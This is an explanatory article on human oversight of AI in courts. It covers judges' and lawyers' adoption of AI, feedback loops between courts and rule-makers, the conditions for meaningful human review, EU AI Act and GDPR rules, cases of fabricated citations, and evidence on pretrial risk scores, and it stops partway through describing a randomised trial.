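# Human oversight of AI in legal systems and feedback between judges, lawyers and policymakers

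## Who oversees AI in legal systems, and what a feedback loop is

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in legal systems means the arrangements by which people watch, correct or stop the AI systems that courts, lawyers and litigants use. Judges do part of this work when they read an AI-written draft before signing it. Legislatures, regulators and court administrations do another part when they write rules on which systems a court may use, and how. Rule-makers seldom see a system fail in a courtroom, and the judges and lawyers who do can seldom change the system or the rules. Whether a mistake in one case leads to a correction in later ones therefore depends on what these groups tell each other.

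### Four places where AI meets the law

Some courts use AI in their own work. India's Supreme Court uses a program called SUVAS to translate documents between English and ten Indian languages, and Brazil's uses VICTOR to pick out appeals that meet a threshold for a hearing, according to draft guidelines for courts from UNESCO (2024), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. HMCTS (2026), the courts service of England and Wales, is exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which supervises the country's courts, lists 82 projects that generate text and 57 that find patterns or make predictions in its *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025). Some American judges also see the output of risk assessment tools, which use statistics to estimate a person's chance of reoffending or missing court.

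Lawyers and litigants use their own AI tools for research, drafting and contract review, and people without a lawyer ask chatbots to explain the law. Courts encounter these tools only indirectly, through the documents people file.

AI can also be a source of evidence. A party may offer a computer system's output as proof of a fact, or produce a recording that the other side calls a fake. According to DLN News (2026), an American Bar Association task force found that judges face questions about how to authenticate such material, what to do when someone claims that genuine evidence is fabricated, and whether the existing rules are adequate.

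Finally, AI can be the subject of a dispute, as when a person sues over an automated refusal of a benefit. The judge then decides what the law allows the system's owner to do. Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, calls courts both users and regulators of AI, since they regulate it by interpreting the law in such disputes. The same system can be both a tool of the court and the subject of a dispute. At sentencing, for example, a judge may consult a score from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, and the defendant may object to that score.

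The four places differ in what a court can do about a fault. A court can switch off its own translation program, but it can't switch off a lawyer's chatbot, so it can only reject the filing or punish the lawyer. A judge's main power over doubtful evidence is to exclude it or give it little weight. A court can also order the owner of an AI system to change it, but only after somebody has sued over it.

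### How many judges and lawyers use AI

In 2023, UNESCO surveyed judges, court staff, prosecutors and lawyers, whom it calls "judicial operators". About 93% were familiar with AI and 44% already used tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training.

The most careful recent figures on judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a short questionnaire emailed in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 American federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, 22.4% used an AI tool daily or weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely, while 38.4% never did. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review at 15.5%. The survey counted AI features in legal databases such as Westlaw as AI tools, and judges used these more than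 general chatbots. In Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), Linna said this was, as far as the team knew, the first random-sample study of federal judges' AI use.

Nearly four in five of the judges sampled didn't answer, which takes away much of the value of a random sample. With 112 replies, sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way. A larger worry is that the judges who replied may differ from those who didn't. Judges interested in AI may have been keener to answer, and judges who use it quietly less keen; the researchers raise both possibilities. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply used AI, the true share of users in the sample would be about 14% rather than 62%. That is surely too low, but the replies alone can't rule it out. Only six appeals judges responded, which is too few to say much about appeals judges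 as a group.

Other evidence on judges is thinner. In Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026), Anthony Porcelli, a Florida magistrate judge, describes using an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that every participant in a National Center for State Courts study used generative AI, but the study covered judges already identified as early adopters, so it can't show how common such use is. Camargo's *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (2026) reports AI in 94% of Brazil's judicial bodies. That figure counts institutions, so a court with one active tool counts the same as a court where every judge drafts with AI.

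Lawyers appear to be well ahead in adopting AI. The software company 8am (2026) found that 69% of more than 1,300 legal professionals surveyed in September and October 2025 used general-purpose generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* puts adoption at 94% among 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom in mid-2026. These companies sell software or information to lawyers, and people who use AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

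Even so, lawyers probably do use AI more than judges. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law firm attorneys report using AI at least weekly, roughly three times the share among the federal judges who replied. In the same survey, 47% report using it three or more times a week, up from 27% in 2025. Because lawyers' use has grown so quickly, the December 2025 figures for judges are probably out of date too.

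Training and rules have grown more slowly than use. Of the federal judges, 45.5% said their court administration had offered no AI training, and another 15.7% weren't sure. Three in four of those offered training took it, so the shortage seems to come more from a lack of training on offer than from judges' unwillingness. About a quarter had no official policy on AI in their chambers, and a fifth formally prohibited its use. 8am found that 54% of law firms offered no training and 43% had no AI policy.

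### Who makes the rules, and who answers to whom

A justice actor is anyone with a working role in a legal system: a judge, court official, prosecutor, defender or other lawyer. An AI policymaker is a body that sets or enforces rules on AI, such as a legislature. Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that help a judge research and interpret facts and law count as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. But much of the rule-making happens inside the judiciary. Spain's judicial council governs judges' use of AI through its Instruction 2/2026, which Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026) discuss in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*. In England and Wales, the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies, according to *Courts*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Levitt, 2025). Senior judges there set expectations for AI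 tools together with the Judicial Office, HM Courts and Tribunals Service and the Ministry of Justice, under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of October 2026.

So the same person can be a justice actor and a member of a body that makes AI policy. Brazil has built this overlap into its rules. The CNJ's resolution on AI creates a national committee of 15 members, and Itabira Online reports that the bar, the prosecution service and the public defenders all have seats.

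Accountability is a relation between an actor, who must explain its conduct, and a body that can question the actor and impose consequences. Lawyers, for example, are accountable to the court and the bar. *AI Accountability in Judicial Proceedings* (Contini, Ontanu and Velicogna, 2024) uses the first part of this definition, the obligation to inform a third party about one's conduct and justify it. The power to question the actor and impose consequences also matters, because an explanation changes little if nobody can act on it.

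Software can't take the actor's place in this relation because it doesn't answer to anyone and has nothing to lose. Contini and colleagues argue that the person who uses it therefore stays accountable for the result, and that this is acceptable only where that person can check the output against the input. Their example of acceptable use comes from many Italian courts, where the judge dictates the minutes of a hearing to a speech-to-text program while the lawyers and parties read along on a second screen and object to errors on the spot. They don't need to know how the program works because they heard what was said. A judge who receives a prediction of reoffending has nothing comparable to check it against, yet remains accountable for the decision.

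### Oversight, review, appeal, audit and consultation

People often use these five words loosely. An invented case helps to separate them: a court buys a program that translates witness statements.

Oversight is the broadest term, covering everything people do to watch, correct or stop the program, up to a manager's decision to switch it off. Human involvement can range from approving every output to stepping in only when something looks wrong. Review means checking a particular output, as when an interpreter compares a translated statement with the original before the judge relies on it. In an appeal, the losing party asks a higher court to overturn the ruling, and a bad translation helps the appeal only if it affected the result.

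UNESCO's draft defines an algorithmic audit as an examination of a system after deployment, either for compliance with regulations or for something more specific, such as bias or performance. It calls an examination for likely harms before deployment an impact assessment. An auditor of a translation tool doesn't decide cases, but might compare 500 translated statements with professional translations and count the errors. Outside auditors often need the developer's help, and UNESCO wants courts to secure the developer's agreement to such audits, as Lazzaro (2024) notes in *Judges, courts, and lawyers are going wild for AI*.

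Consultation is about the rules or the choice of system. Brazil's judicial council held a three-day public hearing in September 2024 before it updated its AI resolution, and the CNJ (2025) cites the suggestions it collected there from judges, other justice actors and civil society. *Pesquisa com 18 mil advogados revela opiniões sobre uso de IA* (Lopes, 2026) describes another method, in which the Brazilian bar, Stanford University and the institute IDP compared lawyers' opinions before and after debates on how to regulate AI in legal practice. People who take part in a consultation give advice that the policymaker is free to ignore.

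The interpreter who reviews a statement corrects only that statement, and the appeal court corrects only one judgment. Neither correction changes the program, so it will make the same mistake again.

### The feedback loop and how it breaks

A feedback loop is a cycle with four steps. Someone records what happened, someone reports it to the people with power over the system or the rules, those people make a change, and someone checks whether the change worked. The cycle can fail at any step.

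Suppose that many witnesses in the invented court speak a language with a single verb for borrowing and taking, and that the program always translates it as "took". A man who told the police that he borrowed his cousin's van now seems to admit taking it. The interpreter notices and corrects the sentence aloud, and the clerk writes down the right version. The witness isn't harmed, but the file doesn't mention the error, so the feedback loop fails at its first step, **record**.

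Brazil has a partial answer to this problem. Judges there may choose whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, but the courts' internal systems must automatically log its use for statistics, monitoring and possible audit (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*). Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use, according to CNJ data in Motta (2026), *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. Administrators can therefore learn that a judge used AI, but the litigant, who knows the facts of the case best, often has no reason to look for AI errors. The logs record use rather than errors, so somebody still has to notice and record the errors.

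Suppose the clerk does keep a list of bad translations. Clerks in thirty other courthouses keep similar lists, but each assumes the problem is local, and nobody sends a list to the national office. This is a failure to **report**. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) tells judges where to report accidental disclosures of private information, but a mistranslation is a different kind of fault. South Korea's Supreme Court surveyed 360 judges in October 2026. About 80% of those handling civil, family and administrative cases had met fabricated citations, meaning references to cases that don't exist or misstate real ones, according to IANS's *About 80 pct of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026). Nearly 92% of respondents wanted institutional measures, with fines and a duty to verify among the options. A survey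 like this combines scattered incidents into a figure that rule-makers can use, though it depends on judges spotting the fakes and remembering them.

Reports may reach the right office and still lead to no **change**. Under the AI Act, the court that uses the translation program is its deployer, and the company that developed it is the provider. If the contract doesn't oblige the provider to fix errors, the court can only warn its staff or stop using the program. Rules can stall as well. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes American judiciary officials moving towards shelving a prominent AI rules project, amid worries about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rule-making and how to define AI. The officials knew the risks well but had difficulty agreeing on a response.

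In the last version of the story, the provider issues an update and the national office closes the file. Nobody runs the old statements through the program again to see whether "borrowed" now comes out correctly or whether the update has caused errors in another verb, and nobody searches finished cases for a mistaken "took" that no interpreter caught. People tend to skip this step, the **check**, because the matter already feels settled, and it is hard to tell from outside that they have skipped it. In its survey of projects, the CNJ counted 92 in regular use and only one that a court had discontinued, and took the low number as a sign that the projects were sustainable. That may be right, but courts that never tested their tools after launch would also discontinue very few of them.

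Writers on predictive systems often use "feedback loop" in a different sense, to mean a harmful loop in which a system learns from records that its own use has produced. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 people are on release before trial, and 20 people in each group break a condition. A risk assessment tool wrongly rates the first group as more dangerous, so officers supervise it closely and catch 10 of the 20. They watch the second group less and catch 5. When the developer retrains the tool on these records, the first group appears to break its conditions twice as often. The new version again rates that group as more dangerous, so the close supervision continues.

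Every entry in those records may be true, so more data of the same kind won't expose the error. Checking for it requires data that the tool's scores didn't influence, such as records from a period when officers supervise both groups equally.

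## What makes human review of an AI output real

The interpreter in the invented courtroom could change "took" to "borrowed" because the interpreter knew both languages and had heard the witness. Many people who check AI output in legal systems know far less about what they are checking, and some do little more than sign it, but their review also formally counts as human oversight.

### Three ways to involve a person

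In the most familiar arrangement, which engineers call "human in the loop", a person approves each output before it takes effect. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator of this kind for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. According to *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026), the tool summarises each side's submissions, the parties check the summaries, and the tool drafts an award for a trained human arbitrator to review and finalise.

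A person can also watch a system as it runs and step in when something looks wrong ("human on the loop"). Italian judges work this way when they dictate minutes to a speech-to-text program while the lawyers read along on a screen.

In the third arrangement, called "human in command", a person sets the aims and reviews the overall results. A court president might tell a program to assign new cases by specialism and workload, then check once a month whether any judge has received too many. Nobody examines individual assignments unless someone complains.

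Having a person approve each output works well when the outputs are few and important, but less well as their number grows. Watching the system run works only if mistakes are visible as they happen. Reviewing overall results can reveal a pattern that nobody would notice in a single case, such as a tool treating one group more harshly, but it comes too late for the people already affected. A court can combine all three methods, but lawmakers have mostly relied on approval for decisions about individuals.

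### Authority, information, competence and time

Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. A reviewer can have any three of these and lack the fourth.

A reviewer's authority to reject an AI output depends on both formal power and how hard that power is to use. Suppose a clerk can reject a program's calculation of court fees only with the written consent of a manager who is seldom in the building. The clerk notices a wrong amount but lets it through. Judges usually have the formal power to disagree with a machine, but if they must write a page to depart from its recommendation and nothing to follow it, they have a reason to follow it.

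The reviewer also needs information from outside the system to check its output against, and some idea of how often the system is wrong. London police using live facial recognition could see the person's face and were free to ignore the computer. They still judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate, according to research cited in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021).

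A competent reviewer knows the subject well enough to see the mistake. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that James Mellor, a High Court judge in England, has described AI-written documents that look convincing until a reader who knows the field notices the invented cases. Reviewers can also lose competence. MLex's *Australian judge warns against AI use in decision-making* (2026) reports that Emilios Kyrou, of the Federal Court of Australia, warned in July 2026 that overuse of AI might erode judges' skills.

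Time is the easiest condition to measure. Imagine an official who must approve 96 draft decisions in an eight-hour day, which allows five minutes for each. If each file takes 20 minutes to read, the official can read only 24 and must sign the other 72 unread. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) points out that checking and correcting AI output can use up the time that AI was supposed to save. If a court buys a drafting tool and cuts its staff by the full expected saving, it leaves no staff time for this checking.

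### Why rules ask for a person at all

The case for requiring human review rests on four premises:

1. Someone must answer for every decision that a court or public body makes.
2. A person can answer only for a decision that they could have made differently.
3. They could have made it differently only if they had the authority, information, competence and time to do so.
4. Rules can secure those four conditions.

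If all four are true, a rule that requires human review can keep somebody answerable for decisions made with AI.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, though the one who answers may be an institution rather than a single person.

The second is less secure, since the law often makes people pay for things they couldn't have prevented. An employer may owe compensation for an employee's carelessness, for example. But accountability also includes explaining one's conduct, and the official with 96 drafts can explain only that there were five minutes for each. Whoever set the workload has to give the explanation that matters. This doesn't excuse a judge who had time to read a draft and didn't. Law360 reports that Sir Colin Birss, a judge of the Court of Appeal in England and Wales, said it would be "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame AI for citing a case that doesn't exist.

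The third premise establishes little, because the four conditions are necessary for good review but don't guarantee it. They describe what a reviewer is able to do. Someone who meets all of them can still accept a wrong answer out of habit, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have changed the decision.

### Green's objection to the fourth premise

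Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but together they called for a reviewer who can override the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on its advice.

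Green argues that most of the research counts against all three expectations. People do override algorithms, but often for the worse, and his examples include American judges using risk scores. Explaining an algorithm's output has not helped people use it better, and in some experiments it increased their trust in wrong recommendations. Automation bias has persisted even when people were trained or explicitly told to verify the output. Green attributes these failures to the task itself, because an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to identify its bad predictions, which is harder than making their own.

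He also objects that a promise of human review lends legitimacy to tools people might otherwise reject, and shifts blame to the most junior person involved. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and said facial recognition hadn't failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective faced discipline, while the people who had chosen the system did not answer for that choice.

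Green wants an agency to justify each algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that staff can oversee it. He also wants the public or a democratically accountable body to approve the plan. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

One reply to Green is that his evidence comes mostly from predictions, which a reviewer can't look up. Nobody can check today whether a defendant will reoffend next year, but a competent lawyer can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists, and an interpreter can compare a translated sentence with the original. In such tasks, checking the output is easier than producing it, so the irony Green describes doesn't arise. This seems right, but an AI-written draft judgment contains both claims that can be looked up and conclusions that can't. A judge who has verified every citation still hasn't tested the draft's conclusion about which witness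 to believe.

Another reply is that imperfect review is better than none. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. He accepts that better design may help, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. These points partly answer the first complaint but do little about legitimacy. A court may still buy a tool it should have turned down because reviewers would catch a third of the errors.

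Defenders of review can also argue that it matters for more than accuracy, because a person before a court is owed the attention of someone who can respond to their circumstances. Green largely agrees that individual justice needs human judgment. But a quick check of a machine's answer doesn't provide that attention, so the argument supports having a person decide the case.

The fourth premise is only partly true. A rule can give a reviewer authority, cap the caseload and oblige a supplier to hand over error rates, but it can't make the reviewer notice a mistake. An agency can test whether its reviewers notice mistakes by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many they catch. Such tests will probably matter more as AI improves, because a reviewer who encounters one real error in 200 drafts gets little practice at spotting errors.

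### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system, where that is technically feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

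- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That covers three of the four conditions fairly directly. Neither article mentions time, although "support" could be read to include it. Neither expressly requires what Green asked for, a trial showing that real users catch errors, even though a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it.

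These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Besides tools that help judges with research and interpretation, the Act's entry on justice covers tools that help them apply the law to a particular case, and similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. A recital to the Act leaves out purely ancillary administrative activities that don't affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Some systems on the list can also escape the high-risk class if they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improve work that a person has already completed, provided they don't profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May 2026, apply these tests to examples from the courts:

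| What the system does | Class under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment, or its reasoning, from the case file | High-risk |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt, unless it also recommends whether a claim is admissible on more than technical grounds |
| Proofreads a judgment that a judge has written | Exempt, if it is on the list at all |
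| Compares a judge's draft with the file and points out factual questions left open | Exempt |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside the list |
| Anonymises judgments | Outside the list |
| Assigns cases by specialism and workload | Outside the list |

Tools for lawyers and litigants are outside this part of the list too, because those users don't act on behalf of a judicial authority.

According to the European Commission, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer. This closes one version of the loophole that worried Green, in which a dangerous tool becomes acceptable because a human signs off. But because the test is based on a system's purpose, the Commission keeps transcription off the high-risk list in its draft, even though it accepts that inaccurate transcripts may affect fundamental rights. By the same reasoning, the hypothetical program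 that changed "borrowed" to "took" would probably also be off the list, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it.

Article 14 also does not yet apply to the systems on the list. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already in service by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If courts count as public authorities, a court that starts using a drafting tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could have almost three years before the tool must comply.

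Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

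Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities have said that such a token gesture doesn't count. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made avoidance harder in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores while the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant the protections in Article 22, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

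SCHUFA shifts the focus from whether a person took part in a decision to how much the score influenced it. According to the German court, a poor score led to a refusal of credit in almost every case. The Luxembourg judges didn't say how much influence is enough, so it is unclear whether the ruling covers an official who departs from a score one time in ten. Criminal courts come under a separate law enforcement directive with a similar restriction. The same reasoning might apply to a judge who nearly always follows a risk score, but SCHUFA was only about credit.

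### Checking, drafting and deciding

Birss finishes writing a judgment before he uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check for inconsistencies. He told a conference in May 2026 that the tool isn't always right but often finds places where he could be clearer, according to Law360. His review easily passes the test because he knows the case, has already decided it, and can reject a bad suggestion in seconds. The main risk is that he might reread his work less carefully because he expects the chatbot to find the slips.

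The draft guidelines treat anonymisation as ancillary, but it can go dangerously wrong if the tool misses a name, because the court can't take the name back once it has published the judgment. A judge who looks only at the suggested deletions won't see the missed name. To review the result properly, the judge has to read the whole text and check for details that together identify someone, such as a village and a rare job.

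Judge McNall, who sits part-time in the British tax tribunal, used AI in 2025 to summarise the documents in a dispute over disclosure. He used the summaries as a first draft and said he had checked that they were accurate and had done no legal research with AI, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. He thought the application suited AI because it was a discrete procedural matter on paper, with no evidence to hear and nobody's honesty to assess. In Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, McNall says that the weighing of the arguments was "entirely mine". Because he had only written submissions to consider, he could compare each summary with its source. But a summary can leave out a party's best point, and he would notice the omission only by reading the original.

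It is harder to tell whether review is real when someone signs a complete AI draft. Milo, then assistant to a South African arbitrator, wrote the first draft of an award, and the losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated the decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed, and said the question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". The arbitrator had explained his views before Milo started writing, and he made substantive edits afterwards. A judge who instead asks an AI system for a draft before forming any view sees one outcome and the arguments for it, and has to imagine the case for the other side. Such a judge might still meet all four conditions, but only by going back to the file and working out whether the opposite result could be justified, which would take up much of the time the draft saved.

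The High Court of South Africa came close to this problem in *FJL v TGO* (2026), which three judges in Johannesburg decided on 31 July. A divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge ordered that they stay at the private school, and kept that order in force while the father sought permission to appeal. Shortly before the court heard his urgent appeal against enforcement, the father's lawyers filed a list of errors in the acting judge's ruling. Real cases had the wrong citations, some quotations came from other judgments, and one case, cited in five paragraphs, didn't exist. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate.

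All three judges dismissed the appeal. Two, Wright and Mahosi, held that the enforcement order was correct and declined to discuss AI, so the binding decision concerns only the children's schooling. The third, Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it because he hadn't had a chance to respond. She wrote that if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court. She then decided the enforcement question again under the real authorities, reached the same answer, and said she would send the judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers.

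Her remark about machines doesn't bind later courts, though the law firm Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* expects it to be persuasive. The false citations are good evidence that nobody had looked them up, but much weaker evidence about who weighed the children's interests, since a judge can reach a decision personally and then let a chatbot supply the references. Opperman's fresh analysis gave the parties a proper answer but didn't settle whether they had received one the first time. India's Supreme Court, which she quotes, was stricter, declaring that same month that a ruling based on fabricated precedents is no decision at all, even if the fabrications didn't affect the outcome. In Johannesburg both sides accepted the acting judge's order as valid, so the court didn't have to choose between the two approaches.

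Proving that a machine decided a case would be very difficult. Webber Wentzel notes that South African judges' deliberations are confidential and that courts presume judges keep their oath unless there is strong evidence otherwise. The errors in this case came to light because one side's lawyers audited the citations, and they would have found nothing if the citations had been accurate. According to press reports the firm cites, a draft policy from the Office of the Chief Justice would require South African judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI to a court document, including which tool they used and what it contributed.

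## What happened when judges were given risk scores

Researchers can seldom tell from a single judgment how much a machine influenced it. They can learn more by comparing many decisions made with a machine's advice to many made without it. They have done this mostly in American criminal courts, where judges may see a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and sometimes when sentencing.

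### What a risk score measures

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk assessment tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use, uses nine inputs: the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. From these it produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local table converts the scores into a recommendation, such as release without bail. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports that courts, prosecutors and public defenders in each jurisdiction choose what the table recommends, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations in two counties.

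*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the research and found that most risk assessment tools use older statistical methods and no machine learning. The PSA's weights appear to come from an ordinary regression, rounded to whole numbers. COMPAS, the tool at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, seems to work similarly, though its owner publishes little about it. Most of the evidence on judges therefore concerns simple scoring formulas. Some of it is also old. Virginia introduced its sentencing tool in 2003, the main Kentucky data cover 2011 to 2013, and a well-known Wisconsin trial stopped assigning cases in 2019.

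Researchers usually measure how well a tool predicts by the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who went on to miss court had a higher score than one who didn't, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. For six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, a systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found values from 0.64 to 0.73. At 0.70, a tool ranks such a pair of defendants correctly seven times in ten, which is useful for sorting a large group but leaves a lot of doubt about any one person.

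The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so a tool could have a high AUC and still estimate everyone's risk at twice the true level. Few studies check for this. Most studies also use arrests as the outcome, and arrests partly reflect how closely the police watch people. Missed court dates are less distorted by policing.

A tool can also be fair by one standard and unfair by another. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group would reoffend if released, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool labels 50 people in the first group high-risk, of whom 30 would reoffend, and 20 people in the second, of whom 12 would. In both groups, 60% of the people labeled high-risk would reoffend. But among the people who would not reoffend, the tool wrongly labels 20 of 50 (40%) in the first group and 8 of 80 (10%) in the second. When groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can make both percentages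 equal across the groups, except in unusual circumstances.

### Accurate, better than a judge, or useful to one

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use simple notation to distinguish a judge's prediction from a tool's. *X* is the recorded information, such as age, charges and past convictions. *U* is relevant information that only the judge has, such as the fact that the defendant's sister has come to court and offered him a room. ε is noise, which is anything that sways the judge but predicts little, such as fatigue or the defendant's manner. The tool's prediction is *f*(*X*), and the judge's is *g*(*X*, *U*, ε).

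They then separate three questions:

- Is the tool accurate, so that *f*(*X*) comes close to what people actually do?
- Is it more accurate than a judge working alone?
- Do judges make better decisions when they see its output?

A tool that predicts fairly well can still be worse than an experienced judge, and a tool that is better than the judge changes nothing if the judge ignores it. Human oversight makes the most sense if judges add *U* to the tool's prediction and the tool helps them resist ε.

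Both *U* and ε seem to matter in practice. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Simple rules based on court data could reproduce most of each magistrate's decisions, but no good rule worked for 2% to 33% of a magistrate's cases. When the researchers read a sample of the hearing records, every case involved a data error, charges from outside the county, or details that the database lacked, all of which a judge can notice and a formula can't. The magistrates also differed from each other. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate's decision agreed with their own earlier one 76% of the time, but with a colleague's only about 55% of the time. Unrecorded details can't easily explain that gap, since they should vary as much within one magistrate's caseload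 as between two magistrates' caseloads.

### Why a court can't simply count its mistakes

When a judge and a tool disagree, researchers cannot always tell which was right, because a court finds out what a defendant does on release only if it releases the defendant. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

A hypothetical court releases or detains each of 1,000 defendants. The tool recommends release for 700 and detention for 300. The judge departs from the recommendation in 160 cases.

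| Tool recommends | Judge decides | People | Missed court or arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 600 | 72 |
| Detain | Release (override) | 60 | 18 |
| Release | Detain (override) | 100 | Unknown |
| Detain | Detain | 240 | Unknown |

The court can check how the 60 overrides towards release turned out, and 42 of those people caused no trouble. It can't check the 100 overrides towards detention, because those people had no chance to reoffend. The judge may have noticed real signs of danger, in which case 50 of them might have reoffended if released, or may have been reacting to noise, in which case only 12 might have, the same rate as among the 600. The court's records would be identical in both cases. An analyst could fill the gap by assuming that detained people resemble released people with the same score, but that assumes the judge knew nothing useful beyond the score, which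 is the point in dispute.

The 90 mistakes the court can see are therefore all mistaken releases. If the judge had detained all 1,000 people, the record would show no mistakes. Lenders have the same problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company that had repayment records only for the applicants its loan officers had approved.

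A randomised trial solves part of the problem. Suppose a second court, with 1,000 similar defendants assigned to it by chance, doesn't show its judge the scores. That judge releases 640 people, of whom 88 miss court or are arrested and 552 behave well. In the first court, 570 of the 660 people released behaved well. The number of defendants in each court who would have behaved well if released, *N*, is unknown, but it should be about the same in both because the defendants were assigned by chance. The judge with scores detained *N* − 570 harmless people and the judge without them detained *N* − 552. Whatever *N* is, showing the judge the scores led to 18 fewer harmless people being detained and two more people missing court or being arrested. The method works only if the scores affect defendants solely through the judge's decision. It also gives only the difference between the courts, not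 the total number of mistakes in either.

### Two randomised trials

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court commissioners, who decide on bail there, received the PSA in about half of first hearings. Court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, and the number determined whether the commissioner got the score, so the assignment was essentially random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The commissioner could set cash bail or grant a "signature bond", which requires no deposit.

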